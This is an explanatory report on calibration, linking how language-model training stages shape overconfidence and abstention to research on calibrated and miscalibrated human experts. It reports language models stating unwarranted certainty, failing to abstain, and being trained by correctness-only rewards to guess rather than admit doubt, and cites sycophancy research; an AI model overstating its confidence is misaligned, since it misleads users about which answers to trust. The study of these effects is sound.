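# How training makes language models overconfident or underconfident, and what the study of expert calibration says about it

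## What calibration is and how a language model is trained

Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right at that level of confidence. Suppose a person makes 100 statements and gives each an 80% chance of being true. If about 80 turn out to be true, the person is well calibrated at that level. If only 70 do, the person is overconfident, and if 95 do, the person is underconfident. These percentages come from *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of what psychologists and meteorologists then knew about calibration. The idea goes back at least to 1906, when W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, wanted every weather prediction to carry a number showing how probable the forecaster thought it was.

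The same question now arises for language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It answers fluently whether or not the answer is right, so a reader needs some other sign of which answers to trust. Psychologists have explained good and bad calibration in people by the feedback they get, their incentives, and the difficulty of the questions. Each explanation has a counterpart in how developers train a model.

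Calibration is a property of a set of judgements. If someone gives a statement a 70% chance of being true and it proves false, that alone doesn't show that they are poorly calibrated. But if they gave 70% to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 were true, they clearly would be. Researchers measure calibration by grouping many judgements by confidence (everything from 60% to 69%, say), working out the share that came true in each group, and plotting that share against the group's average confidence. With perfect calibration, the points fall on a diagonal line. Points below the line mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn about small or tricky question sets, because a quiz made up of items like "Are potatoes native to Ireland or Bolivia?" can make anyone look overconfident.

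"Overconfidence" also has several meanings in psychology. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes overrating one's own performance, wrongly ranking oneself above others, and being too sure that a belief is accurate. When the task is to give the probability that one particular answer is right, the first and third are the same. Nearly all work on language models uses that task, so this report measures overconfidence as average confidence minus the share of correct answers, with a negative difference meaning underconfidence. A model that averages 85% confidence and gets 70% right is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

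### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, works through an example of ten forecasts in which it rained three times. Someone who forecast a 30% chance of rain on all ten occasions would be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not distinguish the rainy occasions from the dry ones. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that such base-rate forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that they stay far from firm predictions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe the equivalent language model, which always gives a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time.

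The base-rate forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. It runs from 0.5 for no discrimination to 1 for perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so rescaling them (making them all more or less extreme by one fixed formula) doesn't change it.

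Two other measures appear throughout the literature, and lower is better for both. Expected calibration error is the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each confidence group, averaged across groups with larger groups counting for more. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all answers, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

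An invented example shows how the measures can give different results. Four models answer the same 100 questions. Each gets 45 of the 50 easier questions and 25 of the 50 harder ones right, and the models differ only in the confidence they assign to their answers.

| Confidence on easier / harder questions | Overconfidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
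| 0.70 / 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 / 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 0.80 / 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 / 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

The model that gives 0.80 and 0.60 has no overconfidence on average, because it is underconfident on the easier questions and overconfident on the harder ones, and the two errors cancel. Expected calibration error detects these errors, but the model that always gives 0.70 scores a perfect zero even though it does not separate easier questions from harder ones. The score also depends on the number of groups and where their edges fall, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense find that researchers rarely justify these choices. The model that gives 0.99 and 0.80 separates easier from harder questions exactly as well as the model that gives 0.90 and 0.50, yet its Brier score is worse than that of the model that always gives 0.70.

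This happens because the Brier score equals the uncertainty in the outcomes, minus a term for discrimination, plus a term for miscalibration. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, computed these terms for 1,514 forecasts by intelligence analysts and got 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074. An analyst who stated the base rate every time would have scored 0.240, so the analysts' advantage over that score came entirely from discrimination, and miscalibration reduced that advantage slightly. In the invented example, the overconfident model gains 0.04 from discrimination and loses about 0.05 to miscalibration.

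### Why honesty gives the best expected Brier score

If an event has a true probability of 0.7, a forecaster who reports 0.7 has a 70% chance of a loss of 0.3² = 0.09 and a 30% chance of a loss of 0.7² = 0.49. The expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.01 if the event happens but raises it to 0.81 if it does not, and the expected loss rises to 0.25. Reporting 1.0 gives a loss of 0 if the event happens and 1 if it does not, for an expected loss of 0.30. A report of 0.5 is too cautious and also has an expected loss of 0.25.

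The pattern holds for every probability. If the true probability is p and the report is q, the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), which reflects how unpredictable the event is. The remaining term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, in Gneiting and Raftery's terms, because any other report gives a worse expected score.

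Squaring the gap is what does the work. Suppose the score were the plain distance between report and outcome. For the same event, an honest 0.7 would then lose 0.42 on average and a report of 1.0 only 0.30, so the forecaster would do best to claim certainty. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, designed the score so that forecasters would have no reason to play the system in this way. Anyone who tries to beat it with zeros and ones alone, Brier wrote, "is fooling nobody but himself". (Brier added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so the figures in the 1950 paper are twice those in use today. The forecaster who always gives 30% scores 0.42 there and 0.21 now.)

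Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the probability they believe, but the rule cannot tell them what the true probability is. The penalty for a small departure from the honest report is also slight. If the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.75 instead raises the expected loss by 0.0025, which is easy to miss in a few hundred noisy outcomes.

### Where a language model's confidence shows

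A weather forecaster's confidence is the number in the forecast. For a language model there are four places to look, and they can disagree.

The most basic measure of a model's confidence is the token probability. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and before writing each token the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probability of the letter B. If a longer answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, their product is 0.68. Because each added token lowers the product, researchers often take the geometric mean instead, here 0.88. Neither figure is quite the probability that the answer is right, because a correct answer can be worded in several ways and the probability is split among them. A common way around this, called P(True), is to show the model its own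 answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability of the "yes" option. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, does this with the options in both orders, and treats the result as a probability of being right only after adjusting it on questions with known answers.

Stated confidence is a probability of being right that the model writes in its reply, such as "61%". A model also expresses confidence through its wording, with phrases like "it is", "it might be", "highly likely" and "I think". The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also describes implicit markers, such as a lot of detail or a claim to expertise, which make an answer sound more certain without mentioning certainty. The model's choice to answer or abstain, for instance by replying "I don't know", is another sign of its confidence.

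A single model can show very different levels of confidence in its wording, its decisions to abstain and its numerical ratings. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 300 short puzzles such as "A pencil is in the red, the white or the blue box, and it is not in the white one. Is it in the blue box?" The pencil could also be in the red box, so the model should express doubt. Its wording was wrongly certain 14% of the time. When it had the option of answering "I don't know", it failed to use it 27% of the time. When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave the top mark 80% of the time. The researchers then amplified 20 internal features of the network that promote words like "might". This corrected 32 of 34 errors in wording and 30 of 82 failures to abstain, but only 1 of 241 errors in the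 numerical rating. So in this model, wording and abstention seem to depend partly on the same internal features, which have little effect on the numerical rating.

The 80% figure should be read with some caution, because the prompt asked how confident the model was "about the answer to the yes/no question", and a 5 could conceivably mean certainty that the puzzle has no definite answer. The figure also comes from one small model, which the researchers ran without the step-by-step reasoning that can reduce overconfidence. But there are gaps in larger comparisons too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27 across four models, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for confidence derived from token probabilities. The comparison was uneven, because only the token-based figures had been corrected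 beforehand. Both measures helped predict when a model would abstain, and each provided information that the other didn't.

Neither stated confidence nor token probability is consistently better calibrated. Earlier comparisons reviewed in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reached opposite conclusions about which is better, and the paper's own experiments show that the ranking can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same. A claim that a model is overconfident is therefore incomplete without an account of how the researcher measured its confidence.

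Most users never see token probabilities, and few ask for a percentage. They judge a model's confidence by its wording and by whether it answers at all, so it helps to have separate terms for errors in these. A model is over-assertive if it answers more firmly or more often than its accuracy warrants, and under-assertive if it hedges or declines more than its accuracy warrants. A model could give accurate percentages when asked and still be over-assertive in ordinary conversation, where it gives none.

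Whether a model answers "too often" depends on how heavily errors are penalized. In the scoring rule that Moon tested, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0, and an abstention some amount t in between. An answer with probability p of being right earns p on average, so answering scores higher than abstaining only when p is greater than t, the confidence threshold. A rule can also set a threshold by giving nothing for abstention and penalizing wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the threshold is 0.75. A model that answers when its chance of being right is 0.6 is then over-assertive, and one that abstains at 0.9 is under-assertive. If the threshold is 0.5, answering at 0.6 is correct. Overconfidence doesn't depend on a threshold, because it is confidence that exceeds accuracy.

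Another reason abstention is an unreliable signal is that a model's frequent abstentions may depend more on the wording of the request than on any estimate of its chances of being right. When Moon added one line to the prompt that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", the average abstention rate across 12 versions of open models rose from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

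### What each stage of training rewards

Training begins with text prediction. Developers feed a network an enormous amount of text, and at each position the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. An automatic procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers to give the actual next token a higher probability. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network had given that token, so it is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. This loss is a proper scoring rule, which is one reason to expect text prediction to produce calibrated token probabilities.

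The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given and does not yet answer questions reliably. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, puts it as "It continues you." Given a quiz question, a base model may produce another one, because pages of quiz questions are common.

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data and the intermediate versions along with the finished models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they trained the models to predict text on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by a further 100 billion selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. For the larger model, text prediction took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 processors, and everything after it took about nine days. The developers deliberately included some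 instructions and worked reasoning in the selected material, so even a base model is not trained purely on raw text.

Post-training is all the training after this point, and it turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good replies and the model learns to reproduce the replies. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that the loss is still next-token prediction, but now on pairs of prompts and responses. The model lowers this loss by matching the example replies, so the training favors true replies only to the extent that the examples are correct.

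Preference training replaces the single good example with two replies to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives each reply a score. In the standard form, the difference between two scores translates into the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring reply, so a difference of 1 corresponds to about 73% and a difference of 2 to about 88%. The assistant then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used this method with a ready-made reward model and added a penalty for overlong replies.

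Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant on a fixed set of reply pairs without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model from before this stage as the baseline. With or without a reward model, training favors the reply that the judge would choose, so a correct reply has an advantage only where the judge notices and values correctness.

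The judge can be a model instead of a person, and some preference pairs are made with almost no judging. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that for 125,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the developers had a large model write the preferred reply and a much smaller model from the same family write the rejected one. They relied on the large model's replies being generally better. For another set, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred replies from the output of 23 open models.

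The last common stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs code to see whether it passes its tests. Developers usually use a correctness-only reward, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. JetBrains chose this over a reward model for Mellum2 because every prompt had an unambiguous check, and a reward model would only have added noise (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026).

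Their method was a variant of GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares a model's attempts with one another. In its basic form, the model tries the same problem several times, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes the two right attempts more likely, because their reward is 0.75 above the average, and the six wrong ones less likely, because theirs is 0.25 below it. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation that reaches the same answer, and "I don't know" gets the same 0 as a mistake. Any answer that has a chance of being right therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of zero in the scoring rule described above.

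Real training runs vary more than this sequence suggests. Reinforcement learning for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 also covered general chat, where no program can check whether a reply is right. The order of the stages can also differ. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that the developers of Apertus, a Swiss open model, put reinforcement learning before DPO. One branch of Olmo 3 applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first training it on example replies.

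Researchers can use these published intermediate versions to measure how confidence changes at each stage. As Moon acknowledges, this comparison is only observational. Each stage introduces new data as well as a new reward, and starts from the model the previous stage produced, so a change after DPO may come mostly from the particular pairs the developers used rather than from preference training itself. Experiments that vary the reward and hold the data fixed give stronger evidence about the cause.

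## Which professions are well calibrated and which are not

The evidence about human experts is also mostly observational, since people aren't randomly assigned to professions. It comes largely from field studies of single professions, in which people gave probabilities as part of their work or in a similar setting. Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded from the early studies that weather forecasters were quite well calibrated and that most other people were overconfident. Later work has broadly supported that ranking, but it has also found a profession that errs towards caution and others that are well calibrated on one kind of question and poorly calibrated on another.

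### Weather forecasters and expert bridge players

The US National Weather Service began giving the public a probability of rain nationwide in 1965 (Murphy and Winkler, 1984, *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology*), so its forecasters have stated the same kind of probability many thousands of times. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reviewed results from the rain forecasts and from experiments with daily maximum and minimum temperatures, and concluded that forecasters could make such forecasts reliably ("reliable" is the meteorologists' word for calibrated). A 2025 overview of calibration by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, gives the example that when US forecasters gave an 80% chance of rain, it rained 80% of the time.

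*Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) describes an experiment in which forecasters gave a range for the day's maximum or minimum temperature and the probability that the temperature would fall inside it. Finance executives do very badly when researchers ask them for such ranges, so the forecasters' good results in the temperature experiments suggest that the format alone doesn't make people overconfident.

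The good results come from forecasts for the next day or so. Wilks (2000), in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, checked official US seasonal outlooks and found that they leaned strongly towards cool and dry conditions. Those years were warmer and wetter than the 1961–90 baseline, and the outlooks scored very low for both temperature and rainfall.

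Bridge is the other standard example of good calibration. Two pairs of players bid against each other, and the winning bid commits one player, the declarer, to take at least a certain number of tricks. In *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge* (1987), Gideon Keren asked players after the bidding how likely the declarer was to succeed. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, the expert players were almost perfectly calibrated. Mandel and Barnes cite the study as evidence that expertise improves forecasts in bridge.

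This is one of the few studies with a natural comparison group, since experts and amateurs play the same game and answer the same question. But it can't show that practice caused the difference between them, because people who are good at judging odds probably win more often and may be more likely to keep playing until they become experts.

Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, repeated the study with 190 amateurs at four tournaments in Warsaw and collected 2,318 estimates. The declarer succeeded only about 75% of the time when players thought a contract was certain or almost certain to succeed, and about 40% of the time when they thought it had almost no chance. The estimates were somewhat informative but much too extreme at both ends. Declarers gave much the same estimates as the opponents trying to defeat them, so wishful thinking is probably not the main problem.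 Paying players for accurate estimates made no detectable difference.

Bridge players are also less well calibrated when they predict their own results. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive players predicted their results before each session and learned them afterwards. They knew how good they were relative to other players and remembered their past results without bias, yet their predictions were overconfident.

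### Physicians, political experts and finance executives

The best-known example of bad calibration comes from *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981, reprinted 2009). Nine physicians at an outpatient clinic estimated the probability of pneumonia in more than 1,500 cases. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, when the physicians were 80% sure, they were right only about 20% of the time.

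The physicians' probabilities were far too high, but Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found that their estimates took into account how informative the presence or absence of each symptom was. The physicians also appeared to use base rates correctly.

Overestimating a risk is not always overconfidence. Suppose a physician gives a patient a 30% chance of pneumonia, but only 10% of such patients have it. The physician thinks "no pneumonia" is the more likely diagnosis, but is only 70% sure of it when 90% would be right, which is underconfidence. Overestimating an event produces overconfidence only when the physician thinks the event is more likely than not. The 80% figure is a clear case of overconfidence, but it comes from one part of the scale and is weak evidence of whether the physicians were overconfident on average across all their patients.

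Physicians can also be well calibrated. In *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit* (1993), four types of physicians estimated patients' chances of survival, and all four were reasonably well calibrated. Those with the most experience and expertise did better overall, and the groups differed mainly in discrimination, which is how well their estimates separated patients who survived from those who died.

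The main source on political experts is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which reports on a project that ran for almost 20 years. According to Collins, in a piece also titled *Expert Political judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the experts divided ten points among them according to how likely they thought each was. The 284 experts made 82,361 predictions. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book with Dan Gardner, about 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the "sure things" did not.

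These experts also had poor discrimination. According to Mandel and Barnes, the best experts' forecasts explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes. The experts did better than undergraduates but much worse than the stronger statistical models that Tetlock tested.

Chief financial officers provide a cleaner test in one respect, because they can't influence what they are predicting. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used 40 quarterly surveys of US finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, from June 2001 to March 2011. Each executive predicted the return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, over the next year. They also gave a low figure, which they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure, which they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. If they were well calibrated, the actual return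 would land between the two figures 80% of the time. It did so for 36.3% of the 13,346 forecasts, and for only 59% even in the least volatile quarters.

Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, extended the data to 2017 and found no improvement. The actual return fell within the executives' ranges 31.5% of the time over the whole period and 24.0% of the time in the surveys from mid-2011 onwards. Their average forecast and the average return were both about 5%, so they were not too optimistic about the market. But their ranges were too narrow, averaging 14.3 percentage points when past returns implied about 41.

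A rough calculation suggests that the narrowness of the ranges accounts for nearly all of the problem. Boutros and colleagues put the standard deviation of actual returns at 17.1 points. If returns follow a bell curve with that spread, a range of 14.3 points centered on the average return will contain about 32% of them, almost the same as the 31.5% observed.

The number of forecasts makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because everyone who answers in a given quarter is predicting the same return. In the first quarter of 2008, all 280 respondents missed it. The original 13,346 forecasts cover only about ten years of returns. The response rate was only 5% to 8%, so the respondents may not be typical. But neither problem explains why the ranges were so narrow. Only 3.5% of responses in the extended data had a range at least as wide as past returns implied, and Ben-David and colleagues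 cite a separate study of Japanese chief executives, based on 50 years of surveys, that found similar miscalibration.

### Intelligence analysts in Canada

Mandel and Barnes found the opposite error in the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. They collected forecasts that 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa made between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts rated the probability of each forecast from 0 to 10. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside the division later determined what had happened.

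The analysts favored the right answer in 94% of the 1,514 forecasts but expressed only about 86% confidence in it on average. A signed index of confidence was −0.076, meaning that the forecasts were on average 7.6 percentage points too close to 50%.

The analysts usually favored one side but stated it less strongly than their record justified. Very few of their forecasts were between 40% and 60%, so they were not simply playing safe by staying near 50%. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at separating events that happened from events that didn't (an AUROC of 0.951 against 0.909), but they were no less underconfident.

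The analysts were more cautious on harder forecasts (median index −0.106) than on easier ones (−0.044), the reverse of the usual hard-easy effect. They were also more cautious on forecasts that mattered more to policymakers (−0.071) than on those that mattered less (−0.044). Both differences remained when Mandel and Barnes considered difficulty and importance together, but the two factors accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in underconfidence.

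The analysis excluded many forecasts. About 16% had no number because the analyst had used a word such as "could" or "might" that was too vague to translate into one. About 20% of the rest had no clear outcome. When Mandel and Barnes assigned 50% to the forecasts without numbers, the Brier score rose only from 0.074 to 0.097. Counting the unclear outcomes as partial ones gave 0.090. These checks support the claim that the analysts were accurate, but they don't test whether the analysts were underconfident. That finding could change if the analysts used vague wording for the questions they found most uncertain.

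It is also hard to say whether intelligence analysts elsewhere are like this. A 1975 study found that US analysts were slightly but consistently overconfident when forecasting military events. There is little other data to compare, because most intelligence organizations don't track their accuracy (Mandel and Irwin, 2021, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*).

### How far the professions can be compared

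These results can't be put on one scale because they use different question forms and measures. The finance executives' result is a hit rate of 36% for an 80% range, while the intelligence analysts' is an average gap of 7.6 points, so we can't conclude that the executives are six times as miscalibrated.

Accuracy also limits how overconfident or underconfident people can be. On a yes-or-no question, confidence in the favored answer lies between 50% and 100%. People who are right 94% of the time, like the Canadian analysts, can therefore be overconfident by at most 6 points on average, but underconfident by as much as 44. At 55% accuracy, the limits are 45 points of overconfidence and 5 of underconfidence. Some of the difference between the analysts and Tetlock's experts could come from how hard their questions were. A forecast that two countries will not go to war in the next six months is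 probably easier than a three-way forecast of an election or of economic growth.

This can't fully explain the analysts' underconfidence, because they were more underconfident on their harder forecasts. But it makes direct comparisons between professions risky, because none of these studies gave weather forecasters, physicians and finance executives the same questions.

The groups also differed in the help they had. By 1984 the National Weather Service was producing statistical probability forecasts for many kinds of weather, so a forecaster could start from a calculated number. Physicians at a clinic in 1981 presumably had nothing like it. Access to good statistics isn't enough for good calibration, though, since any finance executive can look up past stock returns. The Canadian forecasters had help from other people. A manager reviewed each forecast, and other experts and officials often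 commented on the draft, whereas Tetlock's experts knew that researchers would analyze their answers anonymously and in bulk.

Most of the studies also lack a proper control group. Keren compared experts with amateurs, Tetlock compared experts with students and statistical models, and Mandel and Barnes compared senior with junior analysts. The groups in each study differ in talent and motivation as well as experience. The pneumonia study is even harder to interpret, because it doesn't show whether people without medical training would have been better or worse calibrated on the same patients.

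Reviews of many more studies give a similar ranking. The Behavioural Insights Team summarizes two. Koehler, Brenner and Griffin reviewed more than 100 studies in 2002 and found that doctors, stock analysts and sports commentators were consistently overconfident, while economists and weather forecasters did better. In 2023 Sanchez and Dunning concluded that experts are often too certain of their answers, especially when researchers define an expert by job title or credentials rather than tested knowledge. This fits the results for bridge players, whose scores reflect their skill, and perhaps also those for the finance executives, whom the survey selected by position.

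In *How generalizable is good judgment*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) add racetrack bookmakers to the list of well-calibrated professions. The best volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament about world events, are also well calibrated. Mellers and colleagues list parole officers, judges, investment managers and politicians among the groups that predict badly, but that claim is about accuracy, not calibration.

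Weather forecasters' place at the top of the ranking seems fairly secure, at least for short-range forecasts, where the results are consistent and the number of forecasts is very large. The finance result is also strong, because both the low hit rate and the narrow ranges support it. The claim that physicians in general are overconfident is weaker, given the results from intensive care. The evidence for underconfidence among experts is thin, since it comes mainly from one Canadian unit.

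### What an explanation has to cover

The same kind of expert can be well calibrated about one thing and badly calibrated about another, as with physicians judging survival and pneumonia, so a general trait such as arrogance or modesty won't explain these results. An explanation has to include something about the question, such as how predictable the answer is, how soon it becomes known, or what happens to an expert who gets it wrong.

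People can know a good deal about a subject and still be wrong about how much they know. The physicians used symptoms sensibly, and the finance executives were right about the average return, but both groups made errors when they turned their knowledge into a probability or a range.

Repetition doesn't reliably fix overconfidence. Boutros and colleagues found that finance executives who missed widened their next range by only about 2 points on average, when they needed more than 20. The adjustment shrank with each miss and disappeared by the ninth. Weather forecasters and finance executives both learn how their forecasts turned out, so any explanation based on feedback has to account for why it helped the weather forecasters so much more.

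Excessive caution is harder to explain, because most theories of overconfidence don't predict it. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts followed a professional norm against overstatement, which they trace to having to defend forecasts to managers and skeptical readers. This would account for the extra caution on important questions. The analysts' scale may also explain some of the underconfidence. It had no value between 9 and 10, so someone who was 97% sure and didn't want to claim certainty had to write 90%, which looks like 7 points of underconfidence. Review by colleagues could have a similar effect. If several people have different evidence for the same conclusion, their combined evidence is stronger than any one person's, so a compromise between their individual probabilities will be too cautious.

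These explanations differ on whether the analysts were underconfident or only wrote numbers that made them look underconfident. The published forecasts can't settle this, because they record what the analysts wrote, not what they believed.

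## The view that feedback makes the difference

A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on Monday knows by Tuesday whether it rained, and has a few hundred such results after a year. On the feedback view, this is the main reason weather forecasters are well calibrated. People learn how sure "80% sure" should be by repeatedly finding out how often they were right. Where results are late, rare or unclear, the original overconfidence or underconfidence stays. So the view can explain the cautious Canadian analysts as well as the finance executives. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) notes that intelligence analysts get little or no timely feedback on their performance.

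### What people need in order to learn from experience

According to Keren, the bridge experts are well calibrated because they judge the same kind of thing every time, find out the result, and have had a great deal of practice. The similarity matters because what they learn from one contract can apply to the next. In a general-knowledge quiz, by contrast, finding out that you misjudged the population of Helsinki doesn't help you judge when Magna Carta was signed.

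Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, tried to explain why some researchers found that experts made many errors while others found them better than novices at almost everything. The researchers who found errors had mostly studied fields that deal with human behavior, such as clinical psychology, and those who found competence had mostly studied static subjects such as physics. Shanteau explained the difference with ten features of the task. Experts tend to do well when the task is repetitive and predictable, when they can break the problem into parts, and when they have feedback, objective methods of analysis and decision aids. They tend to do badly when conditions keep changing, when each case is unique and when they can't agree on what they are looking at.

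Feedback is only one of the ten features, and they tend to occur together. Weather forecasting has nearly all of them and political forecasting has very few, so comparing the two professions can't show which feature accounts for the difference in calibration.

Although Kahneman had studied errors of judgement and Klein had studied skilled practitioners such as firefighters, they agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain regularities that make it predictable, and the expert must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A predictable environment can still be uncertain, as in poker, where the best moves reliably improve a player's chances even though any single hand can go wrong.

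Feedback can be of little use even when it arrives. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, use Robin Hogarth's distinction between "kind" learning environments, where feedback is quick and clear, and "wicked" ones, where it is late, ambiguous or distorted. An emergency physician sees how a patient responds in the first hours but often not what happens later, and any later news also reflects other doctors' treatment. The patients who come back are not typical of those who left. A manager learns how the people they hired performed, but never how the rejected candidates would have performed. Feedback on survival in intensive care is much clearer, which may be why physicians judged survival better than they judged pneumonia.

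This argument has a gap, because Shanteau, Kahneman and Klein were mainly explaining accuracy. Calibration requires less, since even a forecaster who always states the base rate is calibrated. The unpredictability of the stock market therefore doesn't excuse the finance executives, who could have given wider ranges. To do that, they needed to know how often their ranges had missed.

Executives who forecast the next year's return learn this slowly from experience. They need five years to get five results, and even a well calibrated executive has about a 6% chance that two or fewer of those results will fall within their 80% ranges. A weather forecaster gets five results in a week. But the executives could also look up past returns, so a shortage of results can't be the whole explanation. Presumably few of them compared their ranges with that record.

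*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) adds a mathematical argument for feedback. It shows that people who know how all earlier events turned out before they judge the next one should always expect to be calibrated. Without that knowledge, they should expect it only if they regard the events as independent. For example, someone who believes that a country's capital is always its largest city will get many questions wrong for the same reason in a quiz on city sizes. They can drop the belief after a few mistakes if they see each answer before the next question, but if they see no answers, it will affect their judgments throughout the quiz. The result concerns what consistent reasoners should expect of themselves, so it doesn't show that real people end up calibrated.

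### Experiments on training people

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) provides the best evidence that feedback can improve calibration. In the first experiment, people gave 200 probabilities in each of 11 sessions and got detailed feedback after every session. Their calibration improved considerably, and almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had the same pattern. About a third of the participants used probabilities well on some tasks before training. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

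In these experiments, the researchers showed participants how their confidence compared with their accuracy but never gave them the right answers. So the participants improved by learning something about their own use of probabilities, since the feedback couldn't have taught them more facts about the quiz topics.

Some of the effect of training may have lasted. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 of the trainees on 500 questions, three months to a year after training. The trainees were underconfident by 2.9 percentage points on average, while 12 untrained people were overconfident by 5.7. The untrained group claimed complete certainty for 22.4% of their answers and were right on 85% of those answers. The trainees claimed it for 9.6% and were right on 96% of those.

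The same test included eight people who knew the research on overconfidence, among them Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. All eight were underconfident, by 6.8 points on average. They apparently overcorrected, as one would expect if knowing about a bias in general can't replace feedback on one's own answers. The trainees did well on the test, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff cautioned that its questions were about as hard as those in the training, and that the trainees might have done worse on an easier or harder test.

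Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, directly compared different kinds of feedback. In each of four sessions, participants made 55 forecasts of the winners of college football games and gave a probability for each. Before the later sessions, some received only the results. Others received calibration feedback, which compared their probabilities with how often they had been right, or feedback on other components of their scores, such as discrimination. Calibration feedback improved calibration, again in one step, between the second and third sessions. The results alone had very little effect, and the other kinds of feedback did not do much better.

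This is a problem for the simplest form of the feedback view. According to *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* (Niu and Harvey, 2022), the people who saw only results received a list of their own predictions and probabilities beside the actual scores. They had all the information they needed to work out their calibration, but evidently most people don't do this.

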